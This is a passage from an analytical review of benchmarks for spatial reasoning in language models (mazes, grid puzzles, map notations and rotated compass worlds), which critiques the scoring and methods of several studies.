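Two details make the comparison of prompts less reliable. Qwen2.5's 7B and 72B versions have identical published scores for the prompt with steps to follow, down to the running times. This is probably a copying error, and it weakens the conclusion that the prompt works well at every model size. The study's long worked example of Dijkstra's algorithm also does not follow the algorithm, because it moves on to squares three and four steps away before dealing with squares one step away. With this example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B produced no valid routes. Li, Tao and colleagues suggest that complicated examples make it harder for models to generalise, but the mistake may also have contributed.

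Every prompt in GridRoute, even the one labelled chain of thought, also told the model to return only the path, so the models couldn't write down the distances that a search needs to track. GridRoute shows how well these models could produce a route in one go, but it provides little evidence about reasoning models.

### Puzzles that depend on the whole grid

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) did test reasoning models, and on much harder problems. Its 900 puzzles come from six families, with 50 per family at each of three levels. Most boards are 5 by 5 at the easy level, 7 by 7 at medium and 10 by 10 at hard, and harder levels also need longer chains of deduction. The models read each puzzle as a character grid, with the rules and one solved example, and could not run code.

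The table gives the best score of any model at each level.

| Puzzle | What the solver must do | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Free | Join matching endpoints with paths that never cross and together fill the grid | 72% | 54% | 2% |
| Bridges | Link numbered islands into one network, with the right number of bridges at each | 94% | 88% | 44% |
| Loopy (Slitherlink) | Draw one closed loop along the cell edges; a number says how many sides of its cell the loop uses | 32% | 2% | 0% |
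| Galaxies | Divide the grid into regions that look the same after a half turn about their centres | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Undead | Place monsters so that the numbers visible along each line of sight, including through mirrors, are right | 88% | 80% | 52% |
| Pattern (nonogram) | Fill cells so that the runs in every row and column have the right lengths | 92% | 90% | 44% |

The nine models were GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, two Qwen3 models, OLMo 3.1 32B, GLM-4.7 Flash, Mercury and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 mini solved the most hard puzzles (24%), followed by DeepSeek V3.2 (10%) and Gemini 3 Flash (9%). Given the character grid, no model solved any medium or hard puzzles in Loopy or Galaxies, except that GLM-4.7 Flash solved one of the 50 medium Loopy puzzles. The models did nearly as badly on hard Flow Free puzzles.

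Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that rules about the whole grid are harder than rules a solver can check piece by piece. In Bridges, much of the work is counting the bridges at one island at a time. In Loopy, the answer must be a single loop, so two separate rings can satisfy every number and still be wrong. As with the wall at the start of this section, checking each place separately would not reveal the error.

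TopoBench bases its comparison with people on an earlier report that a human expert solved all puzzles at comparably easy settings, so it is unclear how well people would do on the hard puzzles.

#### Planting mistakes in a solution

To find out why models fail, Maniparambil and colleagues first had GPT-5 mini label the mistakes in DeepSeek V3.2's written reasoning. Among 455 failed attempts, DeepSeek explicitly gave up in 76%, repeated earlier reasoning in 33%, committed too early to a wrong path in 32%, and broke a puzzle rule in only 4%.

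Common mistakes are not necessarily harmful, so the researchers then planted some to test their effect. They gave DeepSeek roughly the first 15% of a correct solution, altered it in one way and asked the model to continue. Each score comes from about 300 puzzles.

| Change to the partial solution | Bridges solved | Undead solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 45% |
| Wrong path from the first move | 45% | 33% |
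| One broken rule in the last step | 56% | 33% |
| Drawn grids that no longer match the list of moves | 58% | 33% |
| Wrong path tried and abandoned, twice | 62% | 39% |

A single broken rule clearly hurt performance, although DeepSeek rarely broke rules on its own. The grid and the list of moves still agreed after the change, so the model could have noticed the problem only by checking the rules. Repetition made no statistically clear difference, which suggests that it is a sign of a search that is going badly and not a cause of failure. The evidence for this is stronger for Bridges than for Undead, where repeating random content in one control lowered accuracy by 9 points.

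#### Reading the grid or reasoning about it

A model can fail at Bridges by misreading which islands face each other or by reasoning badly after reading them correctly. Maniparambil and colleagues tried to separate these causes by changing how they presented the puzzle.

Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and in a drawn grid one token can cover parts of two neighbouring cells. Rows of equal length can therefore contain different numbers of tokens, which makes it harder for the model to tell which cell lies below which. The researchers rewrote the same puzzles as rows of whole numbers separated by commas, so the tokens lined up with the cells.

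After the rewriting, Gemini 3 Flash's average score on Bridges across all levels rose from 58% to 95%, and DeepSeek's rose from 74% to 91%. The published averages imply that Gemini's score on hard Bridges alone rose from 22% to 86%. The rewriting changed neither the puzzles nor the amount of search they require, so Gemini scored low on the original grids mostly because it had trouble reading them. *SpatialBench* (2026), the project page of Li, Zhu and colleagues' maze study, reports a similar dependence on notation.

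The new format did not help everywhere. DeepSeek's score on Undead fell from 44% to 18%, and GPT-5 mini's on Pattern fell from 75% to 53%. Gemini's score on easy Galaxies rose from 16% to 98%, but the averages imply that all three leading models still solved no hard Galaxies or Loopy puzzles. Better notation alone is therefore not enough for those two families. Adding a picture to the character grid made little consistent difference.

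In a further experiment on 50 hard Bridges puzzles, DeepSeek kept the original grid but could also call a program that recorded its bridges and rejected illegal moves. Other tools could redraw the grid, list how many bridges each island still needed, list the legal moves or report which islands were already connected.

| Help available | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Moves and a redrawn grid | 26% |
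| Moves, a redrawn grid and the bridges still needed | 42% |
| Moves and the bridges still needed | 46% |
| All tools | 50% |

Giving the model a list of the remaining bridges helped, but giving it a fresh drawing of the board did not, even though the drawing contained all the necessary information. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty on Bridges is extracting the constraints from the grid, not reasoning with them.

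The results from the new format support that conclusion better than the results with the tools do. DeepSeek's increase from 40% to 50% with the tools is only five more puzzles, well within the margin of error. The tools also do some of the reasoning for the model. Reporting which islands are connected takes a search of the kind worked through above, and listing the remaining bridges takes subtraction. Even with this help, DeepSeek failed half of the puzzles.

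Adding advice to the prompt did not help either. A single instruction to check the finished answer and fix any errors lowered DeepSeek's score on hard Bridges puzzles from 40% to 24%.

### Is it space or long search?

Breadth-first search numbers each square once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the map. Puzzles such as Slitherlink are harder because the solver has to find one arrangement among an enormous number, and for many such puzzles no known method is fast on every large board. A model could correctly identify closed loops and still run out of time before finding the right one.

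A comparison of two puzzles suggests that a task's spatial demands matter too. *Evaluating Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark built from Slitherlink, in which the solver draws a single loop, and Nurikabe. In Nurikabe, the solver shades cells so that each number sits in an unshaded island of that size, while all the shaded cells connect and never fill a 2 by 2 block. A solver program generates varied puzzles, and the models receive them as coordinates instead of a drawing. The models did substantially better on Nurikabe than on Slitherlink, where the single-loop requirement was the main obstacle. Awkward drawings can't explain this difficulty, since the puzzles used coordinates. But Nurikabe also requires connectivity, so the models did not fail at connectivity in general.

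Newer models have narrowed that gap, at least on one set of puzzles. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, also in text. The best score was 33% on both Slitherlink (GPT-5.2) and Nurikabe (Claude Opus 4.6). That is only five of the 15 puzzles of each kind, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The best score on Sudoku was also 33%. Sudoku uses a grid, but it has no routes, loops or connected regions, only rules against repeating a number. If models find it as hard as Slitherlink, much of the difficulty must come from the long search that both puzzles require. Scores also depended heavily on reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% of the 300 puzzles with reasoning turned off and 27% at the highest setting, where 35% of requests failed before returning any answer. It solved 56% of a smaller set when it could make moves one at a time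 and have a program check them against the rules. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none of the puzzles, so these scores, from early 2026, may already be far below what current models can achieve.

TopoBench also has evidence for the role of search. Starting DeepSeek on a wrong path made no difference on easy Bridges puzzles, where it solved 94%, but cut its score on hard ones from 32% to 8%. The model can back out of a bad start on a small board, but a large board has too many alternatives to work through.

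The difficulty of search is a less convincing explanation for models' failures when people find the same puzzles easy. On the path-finding puzzles of *SPaRC* (2025), people solved 98% and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini solved 16%, falling to 94.5% and 1% on the hard ones. People spent longer on hard puzzles, but the models did not increase their effort to match. That points to poor use of search, and letting the models try several times raised their scores. But o4-mini also gave invalid paths in more than half of the puzzles, and its reasoning contained navigation mistakes. A long search might explain why it failed to find the right path, but checking whether a finished path is valid takes only a few steps.

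Models now have much less trouble with short spatial questions. GPT-5.4 scored 99% on Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, a set of questions about a simple two-dimensional grid world. That leaves open how much of the remaining trouble with puzzles comes from their connectivity rules. One test would be to show a model a finished Slitherlink grid and ask whether the line forms one loop or two. The model could answer by following the line, without searching through possible solutions, so a wrong answer would mean it had trouble with the loop itself or with the way the grid was written.

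## One map in several notations

Rewriting TopoBench's puzzles as rows of numbers changed how many of them the models solved, even though the puzzles stayed the same. Other researchers have built tests around this effect, in which they describe one map in two or more notations and ask the same question about each.

Here is a small maze as a character grid, where # is a wall and the traveller moves up, down, left or right from S to G.

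```
S  .  #
#  .  .
.  .  G
```

The same maze can be written as a list of its open squares. Each pair of numbers gives a square's row and then its column, counting from 0 at the top left.

```
Open:  (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,0) (2,1) (2,2)
Start: (0,0)    Goal: (2,2)
```

As an adjacency list, with the same start and goal, it has seven links.

```
(0,0)-(0,1)   (0,1)-(1,1)   (1,1)-(1,2)   (1,1)-(2,1)
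(1,2)-(2,2)   (2,0)-(2,1)   (2,1)-(2,2)
```

A reader can find the neighbours of the middle square, (1,1), by finding every pair in the adjacency list that contains it. The other squares in those pairs are (0,1), (1,2) and (2,1). The reader doesn't have to treat the labels as numbers, so the names of fruits would work just as well.

With the list of open squares, the reader has to calculate the neighbours of (1,1). Changing either number by 1 gives (0,1), (2,1), (1,0) and (1,2). The reader then looks for each one in the list. The list doesn't include (1,0), so that square must be a wall.

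In the character grid, the squares to the left and right are the symbols on either side. To find the squares above and below, the reader has to count to the second symbol in the neighbouring rows. Without the spaces, but counting the line break, the square below comes four characters later in the text, or 32 characters later in a grid 31 squares wide.

The notation should matter little to a model with a stored map, provided that it reads each version correctly. Let r be the chance that the model reads the map correctly, and u the chance that it then answers correctly. If a misread map always leads to a wrong answer,

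score = r × u

A model that stores the same map whatever the notation should answer equally well once it has read the map correctly, but it may still read some notations better than others. Suppose it answers 90% of questions correctly when it has read the map correctly, and none otherwise. If it correctly reads 95% of adjacency lists and 40% of character grids, it will score about 86% on the lists and 36% on the grids. A gap that size therefore doesn't rule out a stored map unless researchers also check how well the model read each version.

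### The order of the objects

In an early test of this kind, Yamada and colleagues changed only how the prompt described a 3 by 3 map. The test was a variant of the global setting, in which GPT-4 reads the whole map before the route.

| Description of the map | Mean accuracy over five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Row by row, from left to right | 0.572 | 0.019 |
| Random order, with coordinates for each object | 0.495 | 0.007 |
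| Snake order | 0.440 | 0.057 |
| Snake order, with coordinates added | 0.525 | 0.049 |

In snake order, the text describes a walk that starts in the bottom left corner, goes right along the first row, up one step, left along the second row, and so on. The model has to work out each object's position from the moves.

These scores give some support to the idea that GPT-4 stores the map as a lookup table. The rows and the random order both supply ready-made entries for such a table, but the snake order does not. Adding coordinates to the snake order should therefore help, and accuracy rose from 0.440 to 0.525. Scores in both snake conditions varied a good deal between runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

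Coordinates can't be the whole explanation, because the random-order format gave them for every object and results were still worse than with the rows. Faulty questions may have contributed to the worse results. In the paper's example of a random-order question, the traveller starts in the middle of three rows and moves down more than once in succession, which leads off the map.

The differences between orders are also fairly small. GPT-4 answered about half of the questions correctly in every order, while guessing among the objects would be right one time in nine.

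### Mazes as lists and as drawings

In April 2026, Li and colleagues found much larger gaps. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat on mazes from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9 cells, with the start and goal in opposite corners. There were 50 mazes of each size. The models received each maze as an adjacency list or a character grid and had to return the shortest route as a list of coordinates.

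The table gives the percentage of correct routes on mazes with sides of 5, 7 and 9 cells.

| Model | List, plain prompt | Grid, plain prompt | List, chain of thought | Grid, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8, 6, 2 | 34, 16, 10 | 86, 80, 42 | 34, 16, 14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32, 22, 10 | 32, 16, 10 | 30, 24, 8 | 32, 16, 12 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 78, 60, 24 | 26, 8, 14 |
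| DeepSeek-Chat | 14, 0, 0 | 16, 6, 8 | 74, 40, 24 | 30, 14, 10 |

With chain of thought, Gemini did far better on adjacency lists than on character grids, but with the plain prompt it did better on grids, solving 34% of the smallest mazes as grids and 8% as lists. Claude and DeepSeek also did much better on lists with chain of thought, while GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference between the formats under either prompt. When the models failed, they most often headed straight for the goal and ignored the walls.

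Adding solved examples to the prompt didn't change this pattern much. With the plain prompt on the smallest lists, three examples raised Gemini's score from 8% to 32% and DeepSeek's from 14% to 48%, but Claude's stayed at 0%. With chain of thought, more examples often lowered DeepSeek's scores.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods tied to a particular notation and don't build robust spatial world models. Gemini's 52-point gap is too big to be chance. With 50 mazes, a score near 50% could be off by about 14 percentage points either way, and a score of 86% by about 10. Smaller differences in the table, such as Claude's 8% and 14% on larger grids, could easily be chance.

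#### Problems with the scoring

An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched one stored route. The mazes contain loops, so some may have two shortest routes. The small maze at the start of this section has two, each four moves long. From (1,1), the traveller can go right and then down, or down and then right. The paper doesn't explain whether the scoring accepts either route.

Ties could have lowered all the scores, but they don't explain why Gemini did better on lists, because both versions of a maze have the same routes. They also don't easily explain GPT-5-mini's 30% on the smallest lists, since Gemini matched the stored route in 86% of mazes of that size.

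GPT-5-mini's score is also puzzling because, in a separate task that also used adjacency lists, it correctly answered every question about which of two places was closer in a 5 by 5 maze. The right answer depended on the distance through the maze, and GPT-5-mini usually wrote out the shortest routes before comparing them. It could evidently read the lists and find short routes, so something other than spatial ability may have lowered its score when the route itself was the answer. One possibility is that its answers weren't in the format required for scoring.

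The results on character grids are also odd. With chain of thought, the four models scored within eight points of one another at every size, although their scores on lists were far apart. Gemini averaged 22% over the five sizes with either prompt. All four models may have solved the same easy mazes, or a fault in the drawings may have capped every model's score.

The adjacency lists describe walls between cells, and a character grid needs a separate square for each wall. A maze five cells wide is therefore drawn 11 squares wide, with five squares for the cells, four for the gaps between them and two for the outer walls. The paper's example is only 4 by 4, and its goal can't be reached because it is in a corner with a wall above it and another to its left. The example may just be a careless illustration, but the low scores on character grids would be easier to interpret if the paper had printed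 a grid used in the tests.

The effect of chain of thought is also less clear than it first appears. The instruction in a third prompt was to give the route first and explain it afterwards, when the explanation could no longer help the model find the route. Yet on the smallest lists this prompt raised Gemini's score from 8% to 78%, Claude's from 0% to 74% and DeepSeek's from 14% to 80%. The models may have ignored the instruction and reasoned first, or the plain prompt may have caused some other problem, such as answers in the wrong format. Claude's results on lists with the plain prompt suggest such a problem. It scored 28% on 6 by 6 mazes and 0% at every other size, and these scores stayed the same with three or five examples in the prompt.

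#### Repeated questions and corner distances

Li and colleagues also tested whether models reuse what they have worked out about a maze. In one task, each prompt contained four true-or-false questions about distance. The fourth repeated the first, so a model that had kept its earlier result would not need to recalculate the distances.

Gemini repeated its calculations, writing out a full breadth-first search both times. On 5 by 5 mazes, it got 94% right the first time and 98% the second. GPT-5-mini also repeated its work and got everything right. Claude often referred to its earlier analysis or pointed out that the question was the same. Its scores on the first and fourth questions were identical at every maze size, but they averaged only 49%, about chance level.

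DeepSeek wrote very little the second time, yet its accuracy on the smallest mazes rose from 50% to 84%, so reuse was a poor guide to whether a model understood the maze. The *SpatialBench* page describes the result as "No spatial memory", which doesn't fit Claude's behaviour.

Recalculating a distance doesn't show that a model has no map either. The whole adjacency list was still in the prompt, and a person with a street map open might also check a route twice.

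The other task asked three true-or-false questions about the corners and centre of each maze:

- Is the top left corner closer to the centre than to the top right corner?
- Is the bottom right corner closer to the centre than to the bottom left corner?
- Is the top right corner closer to the bottom left corner than to the centre?

Li and colleagues reasoned that if models built on their work on earlier questions, they should do better on the last one. Compared with the first two questions, Gemini scored 2.6 points higher on the last and Claude 1.6 points higher, while GPT-5-mini scored 2.2 points lower and DeepSeek 2.4 points lower. With 250 mazes per model, all of these differences are within the margin of error.

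However, a model can reuse little from one question to the next, because each question compares two distances and all six distances are different. A model that knows how far the top left corner is from the centre can't infer from that how far the top right corner is from the centre. Even with a perfect map, it would still have to work out two new distances for the last question.

GPT-5-mini's accuracy on these questions fell from nearly 100% on the smallest mazes to 4% on the largest. Guessing would give about 50%, so at 4% the model was probably not answering at all. Its responses to different questions on the largest mazes were also almost word for word the same, which is consistent with it returning the same failed answer each time.

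The example maze that the paper prints for both tasks is also split into two separate parts, because it has 25 cells but only 23 links, and joining 25 cells takes at least 24. As a result, the repeated question and two of the three corner questions are about which of two unreachable places is closer. A single link may have dropped out in printing, but if the test mazes had the same fault, some questions had no proper answer.

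#### Training on one size

In an earlier experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of T5, an older and much smaller language model from Google, to solve mazes. They trained each version on 8,000 mazes of one size and tested it on 2,000 mazes of each size. The version trained on 5 by 5 mazes solved 81% at that size, 41% at 6 by 6 and 9% at 9 by 9. The version trained on 9 by 9 mazes solved 54% at that size and 78% at 5 by 5.

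Breadth-first search works on a maze of any size, so the first version had not learned a general search method that it could apply to larger mazes. But its training data also contained no coordinates above 4. A 9 by 9 maze therefore had unfamiliar coordinates as well as longer routes, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### Mazes with only one route

*Navigating Mazes with Large Language Models* (van Noesel, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, avoids ties by using mazes without loops, which have only one route between any two cells. It compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answered without a separate reasoning phase. The mazes measured 3 by 3, 6 by 6 and 15 by 15 cells, with 50 tests per size. The 50 tests at the smallest size used only 14 different mazes.

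Each maze came in two kinds of image and nine text notations, including adjacency lists, character grids and descriptions of the walls around every cell. The score was the share of the route that a model got right before its first mistake.

Both models did best with adjacency lists in JSON and worst with character grids and images. These results agree with the gap that Li and colleagues found with chain of thought, and ties can't explain them. Flash-Lite did best with adjacency lists even though the prompt asked for only the answer, so the reversal in Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores with the plain prompt does not appear to be general.

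The size of the drawings does not seem to be the cause, even though a 15 by 15 maze becomes a character grid of 31 by 31 squares. Van Noesel tested this by also writing adjacency lists for the open squares of the larger grids. When Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in coordinates or compass-like directions, it did about as well with these lists as with lists for the original cells. The JSON lists were also the longest inputs, because they named every link twice, once under each cell. That arrangement puts all of a cell's neighbours in one place, while finding them in a list of pairs requires searching the whole text.

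The models often misread the character grids before they could look for a route. On the two larger sizes, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the wrong starting square for 55% of character grids, and Flash-Lite did so for all of them, so r was at most 0.45 for Pro and 0 for Flash-Lite.

Some of these errors may be less serious than they look. The start was always at (1,1), just inside the outer wall. A model that counted from the first open square would label the start (0,0) and score zero, even if every later move was right.

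The notation also seems to have influenced how Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for a route. van Noesel searched its written reasoning for words associated with different methods. Graph search terms, such as "queue" and "visited", were more common with adjacency lists. With character grids and images, they appeared in fewer than 20% of cases, and the model more often used rules of thumb such as heading down and to the right. The model also scored higher with notations that prompted more graph search. This fits better with a model that works directly from each description than with one that first converts every description into the same map. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and van Noesel chose the keywords based on a small part of the data.

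van Noesel varied the notation of the answer as well. The models gave their routes as coordinates, as directions on the map (up, down, left, right) or as instructions for a traveller (forward, backward, left, right). The last of these changes the frame of reference, the system that fixes directions, from the map to the traveller's body.

Both models did best with coordinates and worst with instructions for the traveller, where Flash-Lite scored close to zero. Pro did almost as well with map directions as with coordinates. Since the route was the same each time, Pro must often have found it and then described it incorrectly. The scoring slightly favours coordinates, because naming the starting square correctly earns part of the score.

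### Stories turned into grids

Adjacency lists are not always the best notation. StepGame consists of short stories that describe where objects lie relative to one another. One might state that B is to the right of A, C is above B, and D is to the left of C, and then ask where D is relative to A. Answering from the story means combining three relations, whereas a grid shows directly that D is above A.

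```
D  C
A  B
```

*Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* compares several ways of presenting these stories. A model first extracts the relations as a list, such as "B, right, A". A conventional program then turns the list into coordinates or a grid, which the model uses to answer the question. The table gives average accuracy in percent on questions that require one to ten relations.

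| What the model answers from | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | 44.7 | 67.0 | 74.3 |
| List of relations | 42.1 | 60.6 | 64.5 |
| Coordinates | 73.7 | 75.6 | 87.0 |
| Full grid | 76.7 | 84.6 | 87.8 |
| Grid with only the relevant objects | 86.7 | 84.1 | 88.1 |

The list of relations is the closest equivalent to an adjacency list, and here it did worst, probably because a notation helps when it directly provides information the model would otherwise have to work out. Finding a route means moving from neighbour to neighbour, and an adjacency list provides the neighbours. StepGame questions are about the relative position of two distant objects, which is easier to work out from a grid because it shows where both are.

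In this study, the program combined the relations and placed the objects, so the model only had to compare two positions. On questions with a single relation, where there was nothing to combine, all three models did slightly better with the original story than with a grid. GPT-5.1 scored 99% with the story and 92% with the full grid. On questions with ten relations, it scored 58% with the story and 83% with the full grid.

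Mistakes in the grids also limited the results. The program placed every object correctly when given the true relations, but the models sometimes extracted the wrong relations. That may be why three models with very different scores on the stories had such similar scores on the grids.

For ReSQ, a set of 610 questions about real places and scenes, a language model drew the grids instead of the program. Qwen3-32B scored 80.3% from the original text and up to 85.3% from grids drawn by GPT-5.1, but no more than 79.8% from its own. Llama gained about one point from drawing its own grids. ReSQ questions combine at most two relations, so a grid can't help much. Longer stories would better test whether a model can draw a useful map for itself.

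## Rotated worlds learned from examples

Researchers can change a maze from a drawing to a list while "up" keeps its usual meaning. They can also keep the notation and change which direction each word names, as Patel and Pavlick did with their rotated grids. Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are long out of date, but their study used isomorphism as a control for memorisation, and the same logic applies to newer models.

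Patel and Pavlick give the example of someone lost in the woods, who will know which way is south once they learn which way is north. If a companion mistakenly points east and calls it "north", the lost person will conclude that "south" is to the west. The conclusion is wrong, but the reasoning is valid because it relies only on north and south being opposites.

### Relabellings that keep the structure

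There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the four compass words to the four sides of a square. If opposite directions must stay opposite, "north" can go on any of the four sides, "south" must go across from it, "east" can go on either remaining side, and "west" takes the last one. That leaves 4 × 2 = 8 assignments, which are the eight symmetries of the square: four rotations (including no turn at all) and four reflections. The other 16 put "north" next to "south".

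| Relabelling | Top | Right | Bottom | Left | Opposites kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | north | east | south | west | Yes |
| Quarter turn clockwise | west | north | east | south | Yes |
| Left-right reflection | north | west | south | east | Yes |
| One of the other 16 | north | south | east | west | No |

A reflection keeps opposite directions opposite but reverses turns, so going from north to east becomes an anticlockwise turn. A question about opposites therefore has the same answer after a reflection, but a question about turning left or right does not. Whether a relabelling preserves the structure depends on which relations the task uses.

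This also means that if the lost person learns only that "north" is real east, they can't tell whether "east" is real south (after a rotation) or real north (after a reflection). Once they also learn where "east" is, they can work out all four directions.

Four compass words can be shuffled in 24 ways, and 8 of these keep the structure, so a random shuffle has a one in three chance of keeping it. A researcher who wants a distorted world for comparison has to exclude those 8 shuffles. Patel and Pavlick largely avoided the problem by using eight compass words, including compounds such as "northeast". Eight words can be assigned in 40,320 ways, and only eight of these keep the single directions on the sides and each compound in the corner between its two parts.

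### Naming the position of a 1

Each question shows a grid of zeros with a single 1, and the answer is a word for where the 1 lies.

```
World:
[0. 0. 1.]
[0. 0. 0.]
[0. 0. 0.]
Answer: northeast
```

The grids have up to eight rows and eight columns. The prompt gives solved examples like this one, then a new grid with the answer left blank. Patel and Pavlick used three versions of the task:

- In the original world, words have their usual meanings, so the answer above is "northeast".
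- In a rotated world, every compass word moves round by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. After a quarter turn clockwise, the same grid is "northwest".
- In a random world, the words go to positions at random, so the answer could be "south".

They also tested six other spatial words (left, right, up, down, top and bottom). For these they swapped opposites, such as left and right, instead of rotating them.

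A model that uses the relations between words should do equally well in the original and rotated worlds and badly in the random one. Patel and Pavlick tested this in two experiments. In the first, the prompt contained 20 examples that covered all the words, and only the grid was new. In the second, the model had to give answers that did not appear in the examples. For instance, the examples might show north, east and northeast, and the model then had to name south, west and southwest.

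The table gives GPT-3's accuracy. The column for rotated worlds includes the swapped spatial words.

| What was new | Words | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Spatial | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Grid | Compass | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Word | Spatial | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Word | Compass | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Patel and Pavlick report that guessing at random would score 0.16 among the six spatial words and 0.13 among the eight compass words. The four GPT-2 models scored near chance, between 0.08 and 0.14, in the original and rotated worlds. The smallest model often failed to produce a relevant word.

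Patel and Pavlick found the same pattern with colours. They paired 367 colour names with RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. The prompt showed six basic colours and many shades close to one of them, and GPT-3 had to name colours elsewhere in the range. It scored 0.23 with the true codes, 0.21 with rotated codes and 0.11 with random ones.

### From equal scores to a conclusion

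GPT-3 did about as well in rotated worlds as in unrotated ones. Patel and Pavlick conclude that it was not recalling fixed pairings of words and positions, because it would then have done worse in the rotated worlds. It did much worse in random worlds, which suggests that it was using the relations between the words.

This argument has a gap when the grids are new. The prompt showed each word at least twice, so GPT-3 could have copied the answer from the solved grid most like the new one. Copying works as well in a rotated world as in the original and doesn't require knowing that north and south are opposites.

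Copying should also work in a random world if each position keeps the same wrong word throughout the prompt. The paper doesn't make clear whether the words stayed fixed. If they did, GPT-3's low score suggests that it needed a familiar structure even to learn from the examples. If the words changed from grid to grid, no method could have beaten guessing, and we can't conclude anything about GPT-3 from its low score.

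The experiment with new words gives stronger evidence because the answer never appears in the examples. A model that recalled the usual pairings would call the bottom of the grid "south" whatever the examples showed, so it would do well in the original world and badly in the rotated ones. To do equally well in both, GPT-3 had to combine the examples with something it already knew about how the words relate.

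GPT-3 may have had little to recall, though. When Patel and Pavlick gave the models a bare grid with no examples, they tended to write more grids instead of direction words. Given a bare RGB code, GPT-3 produced the right colour name only 7.3% of the time. This supports the view that it hadn't memorised the answers, but it also makes the equal scores less impressive, because the rotated worlds conflicted with little that GPT-3 had already learned.

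#### Partial answers that counted as correct

GPT-3's accuracy on new words was low, even though the scoring was generous. An answer counted as correct if it was part of the right one, so "south", "west" and "southwest" were all accepted for "southwest". This means three of the eight compass words count when the answer is a compound direction, and at least one counts when it is a single direction. If single and compound directions are equally common, random guessing would score at least 0.25, which is much closer to GPT-3's 0.30 than the published baseline of 0.13 is.

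An appendix gives the scores when only an exact match counts.

| What was new | Words | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Spatial | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Grid | Compass | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Word | Spatial | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Word | Compass | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The results for new grids are convincing. For new words, accuracy drops below the rate for random picks. GPT-3 may still have learned something, because a model that tends to repeat words from its prompt will do worse than chance when the answer is always a different word. The scores in the original and rotated worlds are about twice those in the random world, but a gap of four or five points is weak evidence that GPT-3 could work out an unseen direction.

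Compound words can't account for the whole drop, since the spatial words have no compounds and fell from 0.28 to 0.09. GPT-3 may have added extra text after the right word, which would fail an exact match, but it is unclear why that would lower the score by 19 points with new words and only six with new grids.

Patel and Pavlick also counted how often the right word was among GPT-3's three most probable answers. With new words and the generous scoring, this raised accuracy to between 0.60 and 0.65 in the original and rotated worlds. However, three different words picked at random from six spatial words would include the right one half the time, and the paper compares these scores with the chance rate for a single pick.

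Ambiguous labels probably lowered GPT-3's scores too. In one published example, the 1 is in the top left corner and the answer marked correct is "left". "Top" and "up" describe that position equally well, so someone who understood the grid perfectly could still be marked wrong.

#### Compounds from single directions

In another test, the prompt showed only north, south, east and west, and the model had to name the corners. Someone who knows the words could work out that the corner between "north" and "east" is "northeast", even in a rotated world. GPT-3 scored 0.12 in the original world, 0.11 in the rotated ones and 0.10 in the random one, so its knowledge of the words gave it almost no advantage.

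The model may have been unable to combine the directions, or it may have assumed from the examples that only four answers were allowed. The published scores must come from the strict scoring, because otherwise a random guess among the four single directions would have been right half the time.

Even a perfect score on these grids would not show that a model can navigate, because the 1 never moves and its position can be read directly from the grid. Yamada and colleagues therefore presented their walks as a harder test.

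### Learning a layout from a walk

*Reasoning or Reciting?*, a 2023 study, replaced the examples with an explicit rule for the changed directions. Other researchers still taught by example but relabelled the places instead of the directions.

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed common words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a 4 by 4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk on the grid, written as a list of the words it passed, and the model had to continue with a neighbour of the last word. Ordinary language does not indicate that "sand" is next to "apple", so the model could learn the layout only from the walk. As the walk grew longer, Llama assigned more probability to valid neighbours, and its internal activity for the 16 words came to resemble the grid.

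Park and colleagues also put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, which conflicts with the order the model had already learned. The usual order remained the most prominent pattern in Llama's internal activity, but the new order was also present. The model still predicted the new neighbours well when the prompt contained enough of the new sequence. GPT-3 may therefore have failed in random worlds partly because it was given only 20 examples, although the two tasks and models are very different.

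A model can predict a neighbour of a word such as "apple" without a map, by finding an earlier "apple" and repeating the word that came next. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that this copying fully accounts for Llama's performance. Disabling the parts of Llama that do the copying made its predictions much worse.

Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it because accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, unlike the curve they calculated for copying. But their calculation assumed that a model copies perfectly once a word has appeared once or twice. A model that copied less reliably at first could produce a different curve.

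Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, conclude that Llama both copies and infers the overall structure. In one experiment, they took internal activity from the end of a prompt about a grid and inserted it at the end of a prompt about a ring. Llama then favoured neighbours on the grid, including some whose links did not appear in the ring prompt. But those links could have appeared in the grid prompt, so the inserted activity may have carried a copied answer.

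#### Questions that copying cannot answer

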